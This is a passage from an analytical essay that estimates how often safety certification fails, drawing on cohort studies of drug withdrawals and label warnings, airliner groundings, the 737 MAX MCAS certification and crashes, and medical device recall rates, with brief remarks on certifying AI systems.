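None of these works includes a claim about how often certification fails, so the charge of selective citation doesn't fully apply to them. But they are only a handful, and speeches or social media posts may well be less careful. The charge does apply to the slogan that official assurances of safety can't be trusted, which implies that they often fail, and equally to Andreessen's "most – all?".

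One way to sort claims based on famous failures is to ask whether they would still be justified if only one certificate in 10,000 were a false assurance. The claim that an approved machine can kill people through a fault that testing missed would still be justified, and so would the claim that assessors go easier on the clients who pay them. The claim that a declaration of AI alignment will probably be false would not be, unless the person making it had other reasons specific to AI.

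A famous case can give good reasons to doubt a particular system. An engineer who has read about the Therac-25 has good grounds to refuse to approve a radiotherapy machine that relies on software alone to stop the beam, whatever the failure rate of certified machines in general.

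## How often are approved drugs later found unsafe?

Drugs are among the easiest certified products to count because regulators publish both approvals and withdrawals. In a cohort study, researchers take every drug approved in a given period and track how many prove unsafe over the following years. This avoids the main fault of a list of disasters, which leaves out the drugs that never caused trouble.

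### Withdrawals

Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs*, followed the 528 drugs with new active ingredients that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009. By October 2013, companies or regulators had withdrawn 22 of them, or 4.2%. With so few withdrawals, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 5.9%. Half of the 22 had gone within 1,271 days of approval, about three and a half years, but a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin lasted 21 years before a cancer risk ended its sale. Eleven of the 22 had never carried a serious safety warning. (One of them, the diabetes drug troglitazone, never went on sale in Canada. Lexchin counted it anyway because Canada had approved it, which is the right choice for a study of certificates.)

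The rate hardly differed between the four five-year periods, at 3.9%, 4.2%, 4.2% and 4.4%. Lexchin suggests that neither the review before approval nor the monitoring afterwards became more or less rigorous. But reports of side effects rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011 while prescriptions only doubled, so monitoring may have improved while the review became less rigorous. He couldn't tell which explanation was right without the regulator's internal documents.

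Other countries' rates are similar. In the United States, Lasser and colleagues found that 16 of 548 drugs approved from 1975 to 1999 had left the market (about 3%), according to NEJM Clinician (2002). A later study of approvals up to 2009 found 32 safety withdrawals among 748 drugs (4.3%), The Hospitalist reported. Lexchin also cites a European figure of 16 in 289 (5.5%) for drugs approved from 1999 to 2009.

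Downing and colleagues got a lower figure. They followed, for a median of 11.7 years, 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and Medical Xpress (2017) reports that three (1.4%) were withdrawn. Scientific American's *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* names them as Bextra for inflammation, Zelnorm for irritable bowel syndrome and Raptiva for psoriasis.

All three are also on Lexchin's list, along with seven others that Canada approved between 2000 and 2009, which makes 10 withdrawals among 233 drugs. Part of the gap arises because Lexchin counted three drugs that were not clearly withdrawn for safety reasons, including an anti-clotting drug that had failed to show a benefit. Without them, Canada's rate for the decade is 3%, and a difference between seven withdrawals and three could easily be chance in groups of this size.

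### From 1% to 70%

Withdrawal is the most drastic action taken against an approved drug, and most studies also count milder ones. In the United States, the strongest of these is a boxed warning, which tells doctors on the label that the drug carries a significant risk of serious or life-threatening harm. The FDA also issues safety communications, which are public notices about newly found risks. Besides the three withdrawals, Downing and colleagues counted 61 new boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. Together these actions affected 71 of the 222 drugs, so the failure rate is 32% if all of them count and 1.4% if only withdrawals do.

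*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) gives an even wider range for 214 rare-disease drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2018. None left the market permanently for safety reasons, though one, Iclusig, was suspended for two months because of life-threatening blood clots. Eight drugs (3.7%) received a first boxed warning. Adding the suspension and the drugs whose existing boxed warnings the FDA strengthened brings the total to 31 drugs (14.5%). Counting every safety-related label change brings it to 148 drugs (69.2%).

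*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious illness onto the market based on an early sign, such as shrinking tumours, while the company runs further studies to confirm that patients benefit. By April 2025, two of the drugs (3.8%) had left the market for safety reasons and six had received new boxed warnings. In all, 36 (69.2%) had some kind of safety action. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label.

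Downing and colleagues did not count such additions. Their figure was 21.4% for cancer and blood-disease drugs, the lowest of any field, and 60% for psychiatric drugs, according to Fricker, a reporter for the news service ecancer. Much of the difference between 21.4% and 69.2% probably comes from differences in counting, rather than from cancer drugs becoming much more dangerous.

| Drugs approved | Number | Withdrawn | Widest count of later safety problems |
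|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1975–1999 | 548 | 2.9% | 10.2% (withdrawals and boxed warnings) |
| Canada, 1990–2009 | 528 | 4.2% | not counted |
| US, 2001–2010 | 222 | 1.4% | 32% (also safety communications) |
| US, rare diseases, 1999–2018 | 214 | 0% | 69.2% (any safety change to the label) |
| US, accelerated cancer drugs, 2011–2020 | 52 | 3.8% | 69.2% (any safety action, including new label warnings) |

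### Which count matches false assurance?

A drug's approval is a false assurance only if the drug fails the FDA's own test, which weighs its benefits against its risks in labelled use. Most label changes reflect new knowledge about the drug, which the FDA expects to gain after approval, rather than a failure of that test. The 70% figure is therefore a very poor measure of how often approval gives false assurance.

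A safety action after approval may be a sign that the system is working. In the study by Mooghali and colleagues, the FDA had required companies to examine safety in their confirmatory studies of 13 drugs. Twelve of those drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues think that looking harder may find more harm, although the FDA may also have asked for safety data on the drugs it was already worried about.

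A regulator that doesn't monitor drugs after approval won't find any of them unsafe. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched worldwide records of medicines withdrawn because of side effects. Excluding the few withdrawn worldwide, they found about 1.2 withdrawn products per country in Africa and 6.2 per country in Europe. Only 4% of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring side effects, so the lower number there isn't evidence of safer drugs.

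Patients who took a drug before its boxed warning appeared may have run a risk that their doctors would have refused had they known about it, and in that sense the original label gave them false assurance. But the drug stays on sale because the FDA still thinks it worth having once doctors know the risk. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* argues that boxed warnings measure drug safety better than withdrawals do, because withdrawals are rare and depend on more than how safe the drug is. That is a good reason to use boxed warnings to compare approvals from different decades, but they are a weaker measure of false assurance because they don't show that the FDA should have refused the drug.

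Withdrawal for safety fits best, since it means that a company or regulator decided no change to the label would make the drug acceptable. But some withdrawals don't show that the approval was a mistake. In 2002, GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, pointed out that withdrawing a drug is a judgement about its risks and benefits compared with the alternatives. Rezulin (troglitazone) caused deaths from liver failure but stayed on the US market until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. A drug like that could be acceptable when it is approved and unacceptable three years later without anybody having made a mistake. Other drugs did harm when people used them in ways the label warned against or didn't cover. Seldane caused dangerous heart rhythms in combination with medicines that its label warned against, and doctors prescribed the diet drug Pondimin for long periods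 alongside a second drug, a use the FDA had not approved.

Regulators also disagree with each other. Onakpoya and colleagues found that 179 of their 462 products, or 39%, were withdrawn in only one country, and 43 were withdrawn worldwide. Some of the 179 may never have been sold elsewhere, but that probably doesn't explain all of them. The evidence was often thin too, since 71% of the withdrawals rested on case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients.

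A drug with no benefit also fails the FDA's standard, however mild its side effects. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 31 of those uses, or 19%, had lost their approval. Twelve had shown no benefit, nine lacked the promised confirming data, and ten had problems with safety, effectiveness or both. In one well-known case, the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, the confirming trial did not show that Avastin lengthened women's lives, and taking it had put them at risk of life-threatening side effects. The FDA revoked that approval in 2011.

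Counting all 31 as false assurances would be unfair, because the FDA had claimed only that a benefit was reasonably likely. Some provisional approvals ought to fail. If none did, the FDA would probably be waiting for more evidence than the scheme calls for. But patients may not know that their drug's approval is provisional, and a failure rate of about one in five is far higher than the 3% to 5% that most older studies found for ordinary withdrawals.

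For drugs in general, the best estimate of the false assurance rate is the withdrawal rate, which is a few percent. If drugs that later needed a boxed warning also count as false assurances, the rate is at least 10%.

### Why recent approvals look safer

The FDA reported in 1999 that 3.2% of the new drugs approved from 1979 to 1983 had left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved from 1984 to 1988, 1.6% from 1989 to 1993, and "only 1.2 percent" from 1994 to 1998 (FDA, 1999). Since 1992, companies had been paying the agency fees in return for faster reviews. The falling rate seemed to be evidence against critics' worry that speed would let dangerous drugs through.

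But the older drugs had been on sale for 15 years or more, and some of the newest for less than one. Statisticians call this right-censoring, meaning that observation stops before some events have had time to happen. A drug approved in December 1998 and withdrawn in 2002 counts as a success in a table printed in 1999.

GAO's list of withdrawals includes five drugs with new ingredients from the 1994–1998 group, all approved in 1997. Posicor and Duract had been withdrawn by the summer of 1999, and Raxar followed late that year, Rezulin in 2000 and Baycol in 2001. If the 1.2% counted only the first two, all five would raise it to 3%. In a later FDA count, 11 of the 314 new drugs submitted from 1993 to 2004 had been withdrawn for safety reasons by the end of 2007. That is 3.5%, the same as for the drugs of 1984 to 1988, and the newest of the 314 had not been on the market long.

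Every new approval also lowers the rate. FDA's *Notes on the FY 2000 PDUFA Performance Report to Congress* says one of its withdrawal rates fell from 2.7% to 2.5% because the agency had approved more drugs that year and none had been withdrawn. The new drugs counted in the total immediately, though there had been little time for them to fail.

Critics of the FDA could also choose periods that favored their argument. GAO found that the withdrawal rate rose from 1.56% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 to 5.34% for those approved from 1997 to 2000, which works out to an increase from two drugs to seven. If each of those nine withdrawals were equally likely to fall in either period, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. Over eight-year periods, the rate was 3.10% before the fees and 3.47% after. The FDA correctly objected that the four-year figures rested on too few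 withdrawals, but its own 1.2% figure had the same problem.

Unequal follow-up also affects Lexchin's steady rate of about 4%, because he followed his oldest drugs for over 23 years and his newest for under four. The dates in his list allow a fairer comparison that counts only withdrawals within 1,370 days of approval, the follow-up time for his newest drug. On that count, 1 of 129 drugs from the first period was withdrawn (0.8%), 6 of 166 from the second (3.6%), 1 of 119 from the third (0.8%) and 4 of 114 from the fourth (3.5%). These differences may well be due to chance, but the original rate looked steady partly because of when the counting stopped.

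Researchers usually correct for unequal follow-up by estimating how many drugs would have had a problem within a fixed number of years after approval, counting each drug only for the years it was followed. Downing and colleagues estimated 31% at ten years, close to their simple count of 32% because they had followed most of their drugs for about that long. About 10% of Lasser and colleagues' 548 drugs had received a boxed warning or left the market, but California Healthline's *One in Ten Prescription Drugs Either Pulled from Market, Get Label Warning* reports that they expected 20% to do so within 25 years. Boxed warnings are especially slow to appear. In the larger American study, half of them came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years.

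*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) also reports 21.2 boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs before the law that introduced the fees, and 26.7 after. Faster reviews or better monitoring could explain the rise. But Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer safety problems, perhaps because the FDA can decide quickly when the evidence is clear.

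### Drugs approved since 2010

The largest recent cohort is in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026), which looked at 498 new medicines that the European Union approved from 2011 to 2023. By October 2025, 42 of them, or 8.4%, had left the market. In their withdrawal letters, companies gave safety as the reason for only one, Picato, a gel for sun-damaged skin that was later found to be associated with more skin cancer. They gave "commercial reasons" for the other 41.

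Taken at face value, the false assurance rate for these medicines is 0.2%. Right-censoring can't explain a figure that low. Within 1,370 days of approval, 2.3% of Lexchin's drugs (12 of 528) had been withdrawn. If approvals were spread evenly over the years, about 420 of the European medicines had been on the market for at least that long. At Lexchin's rate, roughly ten of them would have been withdrawn for safety, rather than one.

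Perhaps regulators have become better at refusing bad drugs, or at keeping risky ones usable through warnings and restrictions. The mix of drugs has also changed. About a third of the 498 were for rare diseases and 30% were for cancer, and regulators accept more harm from a drug when patients have few alternatives. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' finding that none of the rare-disease drugs they studied was permanently withdrawn for safety.

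The letters may also leave out safety problems. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) found 166 drugs removed from the US market since 1955. The FDA withdrew 78, and the manufacturers stopped selling the other 88. Manufacturers dropped many of those 88 for business reasons or because they were obsolete, but they dropped some over safety, including sitaxentan, which damaged the liver. Business and safety reasons can be hard to separate. If a drug has worse side effects than its rivals, doctors stop prescribing it, and the company can then truthfully say that it no longer makes money. So the rate for the European medicines could be from 0.2% to 8.4%, though it is probably nearer the bottom, since companies do drop safe drugs that don't sell.

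### Why trials miss rare harms

Most drugs reach the market after only a few hundred or a few thousand people have taken them. Bouwman and colleagues found that the median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for rare-disease medicines. These counts are generous because they include healthy volunteers and anyone who took even one dose. The median across all medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally under 900 from 2017 on, as more approvals were for rare diseases and narrow groups of patients.

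By the rule of three, if none of 1,787 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600. For 333 people, the limit is about 1 in 110. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, there is about an 84% chance that none of 1,787 people tested before approval would get it.

A drug's harm is even harder to detect when it adds to cases of a common illness. If 10 in every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 12, the expected number among 1,787 patients rises from about 18 to 21. Chance alone can easily move the number by four in either direction, so the increase would probably go unnoticed. Among a million patients, the drug would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks.

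People in trials also differ from the patients who take the drug later. FDA officials told GAO that trial patients typically have fairly uncomplicated health conditions. Lexchin notes that some trials have a run-in period before they assign patients to a treatment. This can remove people who tolerate the drug badly, making the drug look safer in the trial than it will be in ordinary use.

Testing before approval can also be too short to reveal harms that develop slowly. An international guideline from 1994 recommends that at least 1,000 people take a drug before it is sold for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening, including 300 for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues note that the guideline gives no reason for these numbers. A harm that takes a year to develop could affect 3% of patients and still not appear among the 100. Only 54% of the ordinary long-term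 medicines met the recommendations for total numbers and six months' use. Among long-term medicines for rare diseases, which the guideline wasn't really written for, 1 in 101 did.

Europe approved the gel Picato in 2012, and it stayed on the market until 2020. Its trials included 1,165 people, but the longest recorded treatment lasted three days, far too short to reveal a skin cancer.

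## How often are certified airliners later found unsafe?

Researchers who study drugs usually count how many approved products failed, while the airline industry counts fatal accidents per flight. By that measure, its record is very good. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025. At the later rate, someone who took a flight every day would be on one with a fatal accident about once every 15,000 years, on average.

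Accident figures vary a lot from year to year. In 2025, airlines flew 38.7 million flights and had 8 fatal accidents, which killed 394 people on board. Two crashes, one of them Air India flight 171, accounted for over 77% of those deaths. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists another 35 people who died on the ground or in other aircraft.

These are harm rates, and a passenger deciding whether to fly needs nothing else.

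### Accidents per flight

The manufacturers' figures cover a longer period. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures since 1959, only 31 of them in the last ten years. Between the last two decades, the fatal accident rate fell by 60%, for reasons that include much besides certification. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology:

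| Generation | Examples | In service from | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comet, Boeing 707 | 1952 | 2.45 |
| 2 | Boeing 727, DC-10, early 737s | 1964 | 1.11 |
| 3 | Boeing 767, MD-11, later 737s | 1980 | 0.14 |
| 4 | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 and 787 | 1988 | 0.04 |

The first-generation figure dates from around 1981 and the second-generation figure from around 2008, because Airbus stops each series when a generation no longer makes a million flights a year. The table therefore partly compares old decades with new ones. The last two figures both run to 2025 and are easier to compare. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation, although it entered service in 2017, so its crashes count against the older group. That is defensible because the MAX lacks the electronic flight protections that define the fourth generation, but Airbus has a commercial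 interest in the comparison, since its own jets made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

Both manufacturers' statistics leave out the deadliest crash of 2025 because it has not yet been classified. Air India 171, a Boeing 787, crashed just after takeoff in June and killed 260 people. Airbus counts three fatal accidents for the year, or 0.09 per million flights. Including Air India 171 would raise the total to four, or 0.11 per million. Boeing only recently added a 2016 EgyptAir crash to its figures, after the crash was reclassified. As with recent drugs, the latest years look a little safer than they will once all their accidents are classified.

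Nobody can rule out a design fault in a crash that remains unexplained. Investigators of the Air India crash found that the switches controlling fuel to the engines had moved to "cutoff" seconds after takeoff, but their preliminary report did not establish why. NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) says that the inquiry is in its final stage. But IATA found that states had properly completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023, and only 19% in Africa.

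Most fatal accidents have little to do with the certified design. In Boeing's regional tables, 5 of the 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 are classed as failures of an engine or another part of the aircraft, and that category includes bad maintenance and manufacturing. Many of the others involved pilots losing control or aircraft running off runways. A fault in a single design can kill many people without much effect on the worldwide rate of fatal accidents. The 737 MAX crashes were 2 of those 31 accidents, but they caused 346 of the 1,115 deaths on board.

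### Accidents per design

To estimate a false assurance rate, one has to count designs instead of flights. Boeing's summary provides a ready-made list, which avoids choosing types to suit an argument. It covers Western-built jets above 60,000 pounds, and it has 32 rows for types that have operated in the last five years and a footnote naming 12 older ones, which makes 44. (Strictly, Boeing's list covers only the later Comet 4. The table below counts all Comets as one type, since leaving out the version that failed would flatter the record.)

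The table includes an airliner type if a regulator grounded every aircraft of that type for safety reasons, or if official investigators found that its design caused or contributed to a fatal accident.

| Type | Whole type grounded | Fatal accident traced at least partly to design |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 1954 | Two break-ups from metal fatigue, 1954 (56 dead) |
| Boeing 707/720 | no | Tailplane failure, Lusaka, 1977 (6 dead) |
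| Boeing 747, early versions | no | Fuel tank explosion, TWA 800, 1996 (230 dead) |
| Concorde | 2000 | Tyre burst and fuel fire, Paris, 2000 (113 dead) |
| Boeing 737-100/-200 | no | Rudder fault, Colorado Springs, 1991 (25 dead) |
| DC-10 | 1979 | Cargo door failure, near Paris, 1974 (346 dead) |
| MD-80/-90 | no | Tail control failure, Alaska Airlines 261, 2000 (88 dead) |
| Boeing 767 | no | Engine reverser opened in flight, Lauda Air, 1991 (223 dead) |
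| Boeing 737-300/-400/-500 | no | Rudder fault, near Pittsburgh, 1994 (132 dead) |
| Airbus A300-600 | no | Tail fin broke off, New York, 2001 (265 dead) |
| MD-11 | 2025 | Engine broke off, Louisville, 2025 (15 dead; inquiry unfinished) |
| Boeing 787 | 2013 | none established |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2019 | Flight-control software, 2018 and 2019 (346 dead) |

The other 31 types are the 727, DC-9, F-28, A300, 757, BAe 146, A310, A320, F-100/F-70, 747-400, A340, A330, 777, 737-600 to -900, 717, CRJ-700 series, Embraer E-Jets, A380, 747-8, A350, A220, A320neo, A330neo, Caravelle, Convair 880/990, Mercure, Trident, VC10, DC-8, BAC One-Eleven and L-1011.

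Regulators have grounded 6 of the 44 types, or 14%. Adding the types with a fatal accident traced to design brings the total to 13, or 30%. Because both counts are small, the underlying rates are uncertain, with ranges of roughly 6% to 27% for groundings and 18% to 44% for the wider count. A thorough search of old accident reports would probably add a few types to the wider count.

The list has four rows for the 737 and separate rows for the DC-10 and its derivative, the MD-11. Merging each later version with the original design leaves about 31 families. Regulators have grounded a member of 5 of them (16%), and 10 (32%) belong in the table. Counting families instead of rows hardly changes the percentages.

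Grounding is the closest match to false assurance, because it means the regulator has decided that nobody should fly the aircraft until it is changed or repaired. It can happen without any deaths. When Boeing certified the 787, it estimated that the batteries would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. Two batteries failed badly within the fleet's first 100,000 hours, when the estimate implied fewer than 0.01 such failures, and the FAA grounded the type. But a grounding does not always mean that the design was at fault. The FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979 after an engine tore off in Chicago, and investigators mainly blamed damage from a maintenance shortcut. The table includes the DC-10 because of an earlier problem with its cargo door.

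Under a weaker test, nearly every certificate would count as a failure. The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a certified product, and almost every jet that has been in service for long has received some. For example, FlightGlobal's *FAA takes action to address 737 Max cabin overheating concern* (2026) reports that the FAA gave airlines 30 days to add new instructions to the flight manual after two flights in which the crew could not control the heat in the cabin and cockpit. Like a label change for a drug, such a directive is mostly a sign that the product is still being monitored after approval.

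The latest grounding came long after the aircraft was certified. An MD-11 lost an engine during takeoff from Louisville in November 2025, and TAG24's *Cargo plane involved in fatal Louisville crash cleared for return to flight* reports that investigators found fatigue cracks in the part that attached the engine. According to WTOP News' *The MD-11 cargo planes like the one in last fall’s deadly UPS* (2026), Boeing had recorded four failures of that part on three aircraft by 2011 and decided that they did not endanger flight. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*, reports that UPS, which operated the aircraft, cited Boeing's assurance to explain why it never required the closer inspections Boeing had recommended. In May 2026, the FAA approved a repair, and FedEx began flying its MD-11s again.

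The MD-11 had been in service for about 35 years when it was grounded, Concorde for 24 and the DC-10 for 8. The Comet, the 787 and the 737 MAX were grounded after about two years or less. The A350, A220, A320neo and A330neo, which all entered service after 2014, have therefore been flying for longer than the two years or so in which half of these groundings happened, but it is too early to say that their certificates were sound.

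The 14% grounding rate is much higher than the 3% to 5% of drugs withdrawn for safety in most of the older studies, partly because a crash is much harder to overlook than a drug's side effects. A grounding is also milder than a withdrawal. Engineers can redesign a door or a battery, and every grounded type except the first Comets went back to carrying passengers or cargo. The high grounding rate per design is compatible with the tiny accident rate per flight, since even a badly flawed airliner lands safely almost every time.

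### What the FAA certified in the 737 MAX

In March 2017, the FAA certified the 737 MAX by amending the 737's type certificate, which dates from the 1960s. An amendment mostly requires the maker to show that the changed parts are safe. The main change was a pair of larger engines, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose pointed steeply upwards, the engines produced extra lift that pushed it up further. This made the control column easier to pull as the aircraft neared a stall, although the rules required it to become harder to pull.

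Boeing responded with flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Sensors on the aircraft's nose measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds to push the nose down. It stopped if a pilot used the trim switches, which adjust the tail. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

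The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The design passed because Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category that allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing chose that rating because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. If it had rated the failure as catastrophic, the FAA's rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

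Boeing's first version of MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees and required a second type of reading, the forces on the aircraft, before it acted. Late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raising the limit to 2.5 degrees and removing the force requirement. In 2019 an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

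In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it until he handed control to the first officer, who was unable to do the same, and all 189 people aboard died. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the day before, but a third pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that moved the tail. Boeing's assumption about pilots therefore held on the first of these flights, when the crew had an extra pilot, but not on the second.

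In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, faulted the assumption because Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the tail moving by itself, but not to that movement combined with the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The Lion Air crew faced a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude while the nose kept dropping.

In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after takeoff, again because of a false reading from one sensor, and killed 157 people. This crew knew about MCAS and switched off the tail motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They turned the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

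### How dangerous was it?

The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes before the FAA grounded it, three days after the second. By the usual estimate, it had made about 500,000 flights by then, which gives a rate of 4 fatal crashes per million flights. Other estimates of around 650,000 flights give about 3 per million. Boeing's figure for the previous version, the 737-600 to -900, is 0.04 fatal hull losses per million departures. A hull loss is an accident that destroys the aircraft or damages it beyond repair. The MAX's fatal crash rate was thus 75 to 100 times that of the aircraft it replaced.

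The 737 MAX had only two fatal crashes in 500,000 flights, so its true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per million flights. Even the low end of that range is more than ten times its predecessor's rate. If the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in that many flights would have been about 1 in 5,000.

By the end of 2025, Boeing's figure for the MAX was 0.27 per million departures, about seven times the older model's rate. Most of the flights it covers took place after the FAA let the aircraft return in late 2020 with different software. The new MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises and can't push harder than the pilots can pull. The figure therefore combines the records of the original and corrected designs, and shows little about either.

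In December 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, FAA staff estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A US House committee published the analysis a year later, and its chairman, Peter DeFazio, pointed out that the analysis assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA had already told airlines to add instructions to the flight manual, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

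Fifteen crashes is a low rate for a large fleet flying for decades, although the total sounds like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft. If 4,000 aircraft each made 1,700 flights a year for 30 years, they would make about 200 million flights, and 15 crashes would be 0.07 per million flights. That is about one fiftieth of the rate the two MAX crashes suggest. Airlines were making about 8,600 MAX flights a week by March 2019. At 0.07 crashes per million flights, the chance of another crash in the 19 weeks between the two accidents would have been only about 1%. Anyone who trusted the calculation could conclude that there was time to fix the software.

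The flight record at the time was much less reassuring. One crash in roughly 340,000 flights is compatible with any rate from about 0.07 to 16 per million, so the FAA's estimate was at the very bottom of the plausible range. It rested mainly on a judgement about how pilots would react, the same kind of judgement that had got MCAS through certification. AECL made a similar but far more extreme mistake when it told hospitals how much safer its repair had made the Therac-25. The FAA did act, but like AECL it put a number on a risk it had not yet understood.

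### Has certified software ever caused a crash?

Aviation has a separate standard for software, DO-178, which dates from 1982. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The current version sets more objectives for higher levels, with 71 for level A and 62 for level C, which corresponds to a "major" hazard. Most of these objectives concern whether the developer can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it.

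*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way of certifying AI systems and uses DO-178, the aviation software standard, as a model. It states, citing one source, that no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. If this is true, the record is impressive. Boeing counts 1.97 billion flight hours on Western-built jets since 1959. If about a billion of those relied on DO-178 software, the rule of three puts the rate of such crashes below about three per billion flight hours, for all the software on an aircraft combined.

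The two 737 MAX crashes don't refute the claim, because the software did not fail in the sense the claim uses. MCAS was required to push the nose down when the sensor showed too high an angle, and it did so every time. The requirements were dangerous because they let one broken sensor trigger MCAS again and again. Requirements come from an earlier step, the safety assessment of the whole system, and DO-178 largely takes them as given.

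A claim about software failures is narrower than it sounds if "failure" means only a departure from the specification, because deaths caused by a bad specification don't count. Levy and Perl write that DO-178 requires a demonstration that a system will perform its intended function under all foreseeable conditions. A broken angle-of-attack sensor is foreseeable, yet MCAS performed the function in its specification and 346 people died.

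The same excuse does not apply to the type certificate, because the FAA had found that the aircraft had no unsafe feature. MCAS was an unsafe feature, whether the mistake was in the code, the requirements or the assumption about pilots, so the certificate was a false assurance from March 2017, about 19 months before the first deaths.

The official categories don't settle what caused the crashes. In Boeing's summary, the Ethiopian crash is the only fatal accident listed for eastern and southern Africa, and it is classed as a failure of a system or component. The summary lists no accident of that kind for Asia and the Pacific, so the Lion Air crash must be among those blamed on loss of control in flight. The two crashes are therefore in different categories, although the same software, acting on the same kind of false reading, produced both. The summary has no category for software, so someone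 searching it for crashes caused by software would find neither.

Software certified for airliners has also contained ordinary errors that happened to kill nobody. In 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up sharply because its software had started using data from a sensor that had failed four years earlier. In 2015, the FAA warned that a 787 left powered on for 248 days could lose all its AC electrical power because a counter in the generator software would overflow, a fault Boeing had found in a laboratory. Late in 2025, the European regulator ordered airlines to change the flight-control software or hardware on thousands of A320-family jets, mostly before their next flight, after one had suddenly pitched down and injured passengers. The order covered only aircraft with one version of a flight computer, so the table doesn't count the A320 as grounded. A count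 of crashes leaves out these failures, as it would the blown fuses on the Therac-20.

Levy and Perl want regulators to set an acceptable probability of failure for an AI system and then test whether the system meets it. The 737 MAX already had such thresholds, but its designers applied the one for a major hazard instead of the one for a catastrophic hazard because they were wrong about what pilots would do.

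## Where did a large share of certified products fail?

This section covers medical devices, diesel cars and computer security products because many of them turned out to be faulty after certification. Their failure rates therefore don't represent certified products in general, but they can still help show when certification does badly, because researchers have counted the products as well as the failures.

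### Medical devices

The FDA regulates medical devices according to their risk. To get clearance for a moderately risky device, such as a powered wheelchair, the maker usually has to show only that it is equivalent to one already on sale, as the Therac-25's maker did. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, for which the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally with a clinical trial.

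When a device proves faulty, its maker usually recalls it, which may mean repairing it or changing its instructions rather than taking it back. A class I recall means there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, and a class II recall generally means there is a risk of temporary or reversible harm, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026).

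*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers all the devices that reached the US market by these two routes from 2008 to 2017. By the end of 2019, companies had recalled 3,012 of the 28,246 devices cleared by equivalence (10.7%) and 84 of the 310 with premarket approval (27.1%). Class I recalls affected 0.8% and 5.2%, respectively. Because the newest devices had been on sale for only two years, the paper also estimates the chance of any recall within nine years, at 12.6% after clearance and 32% after approval.

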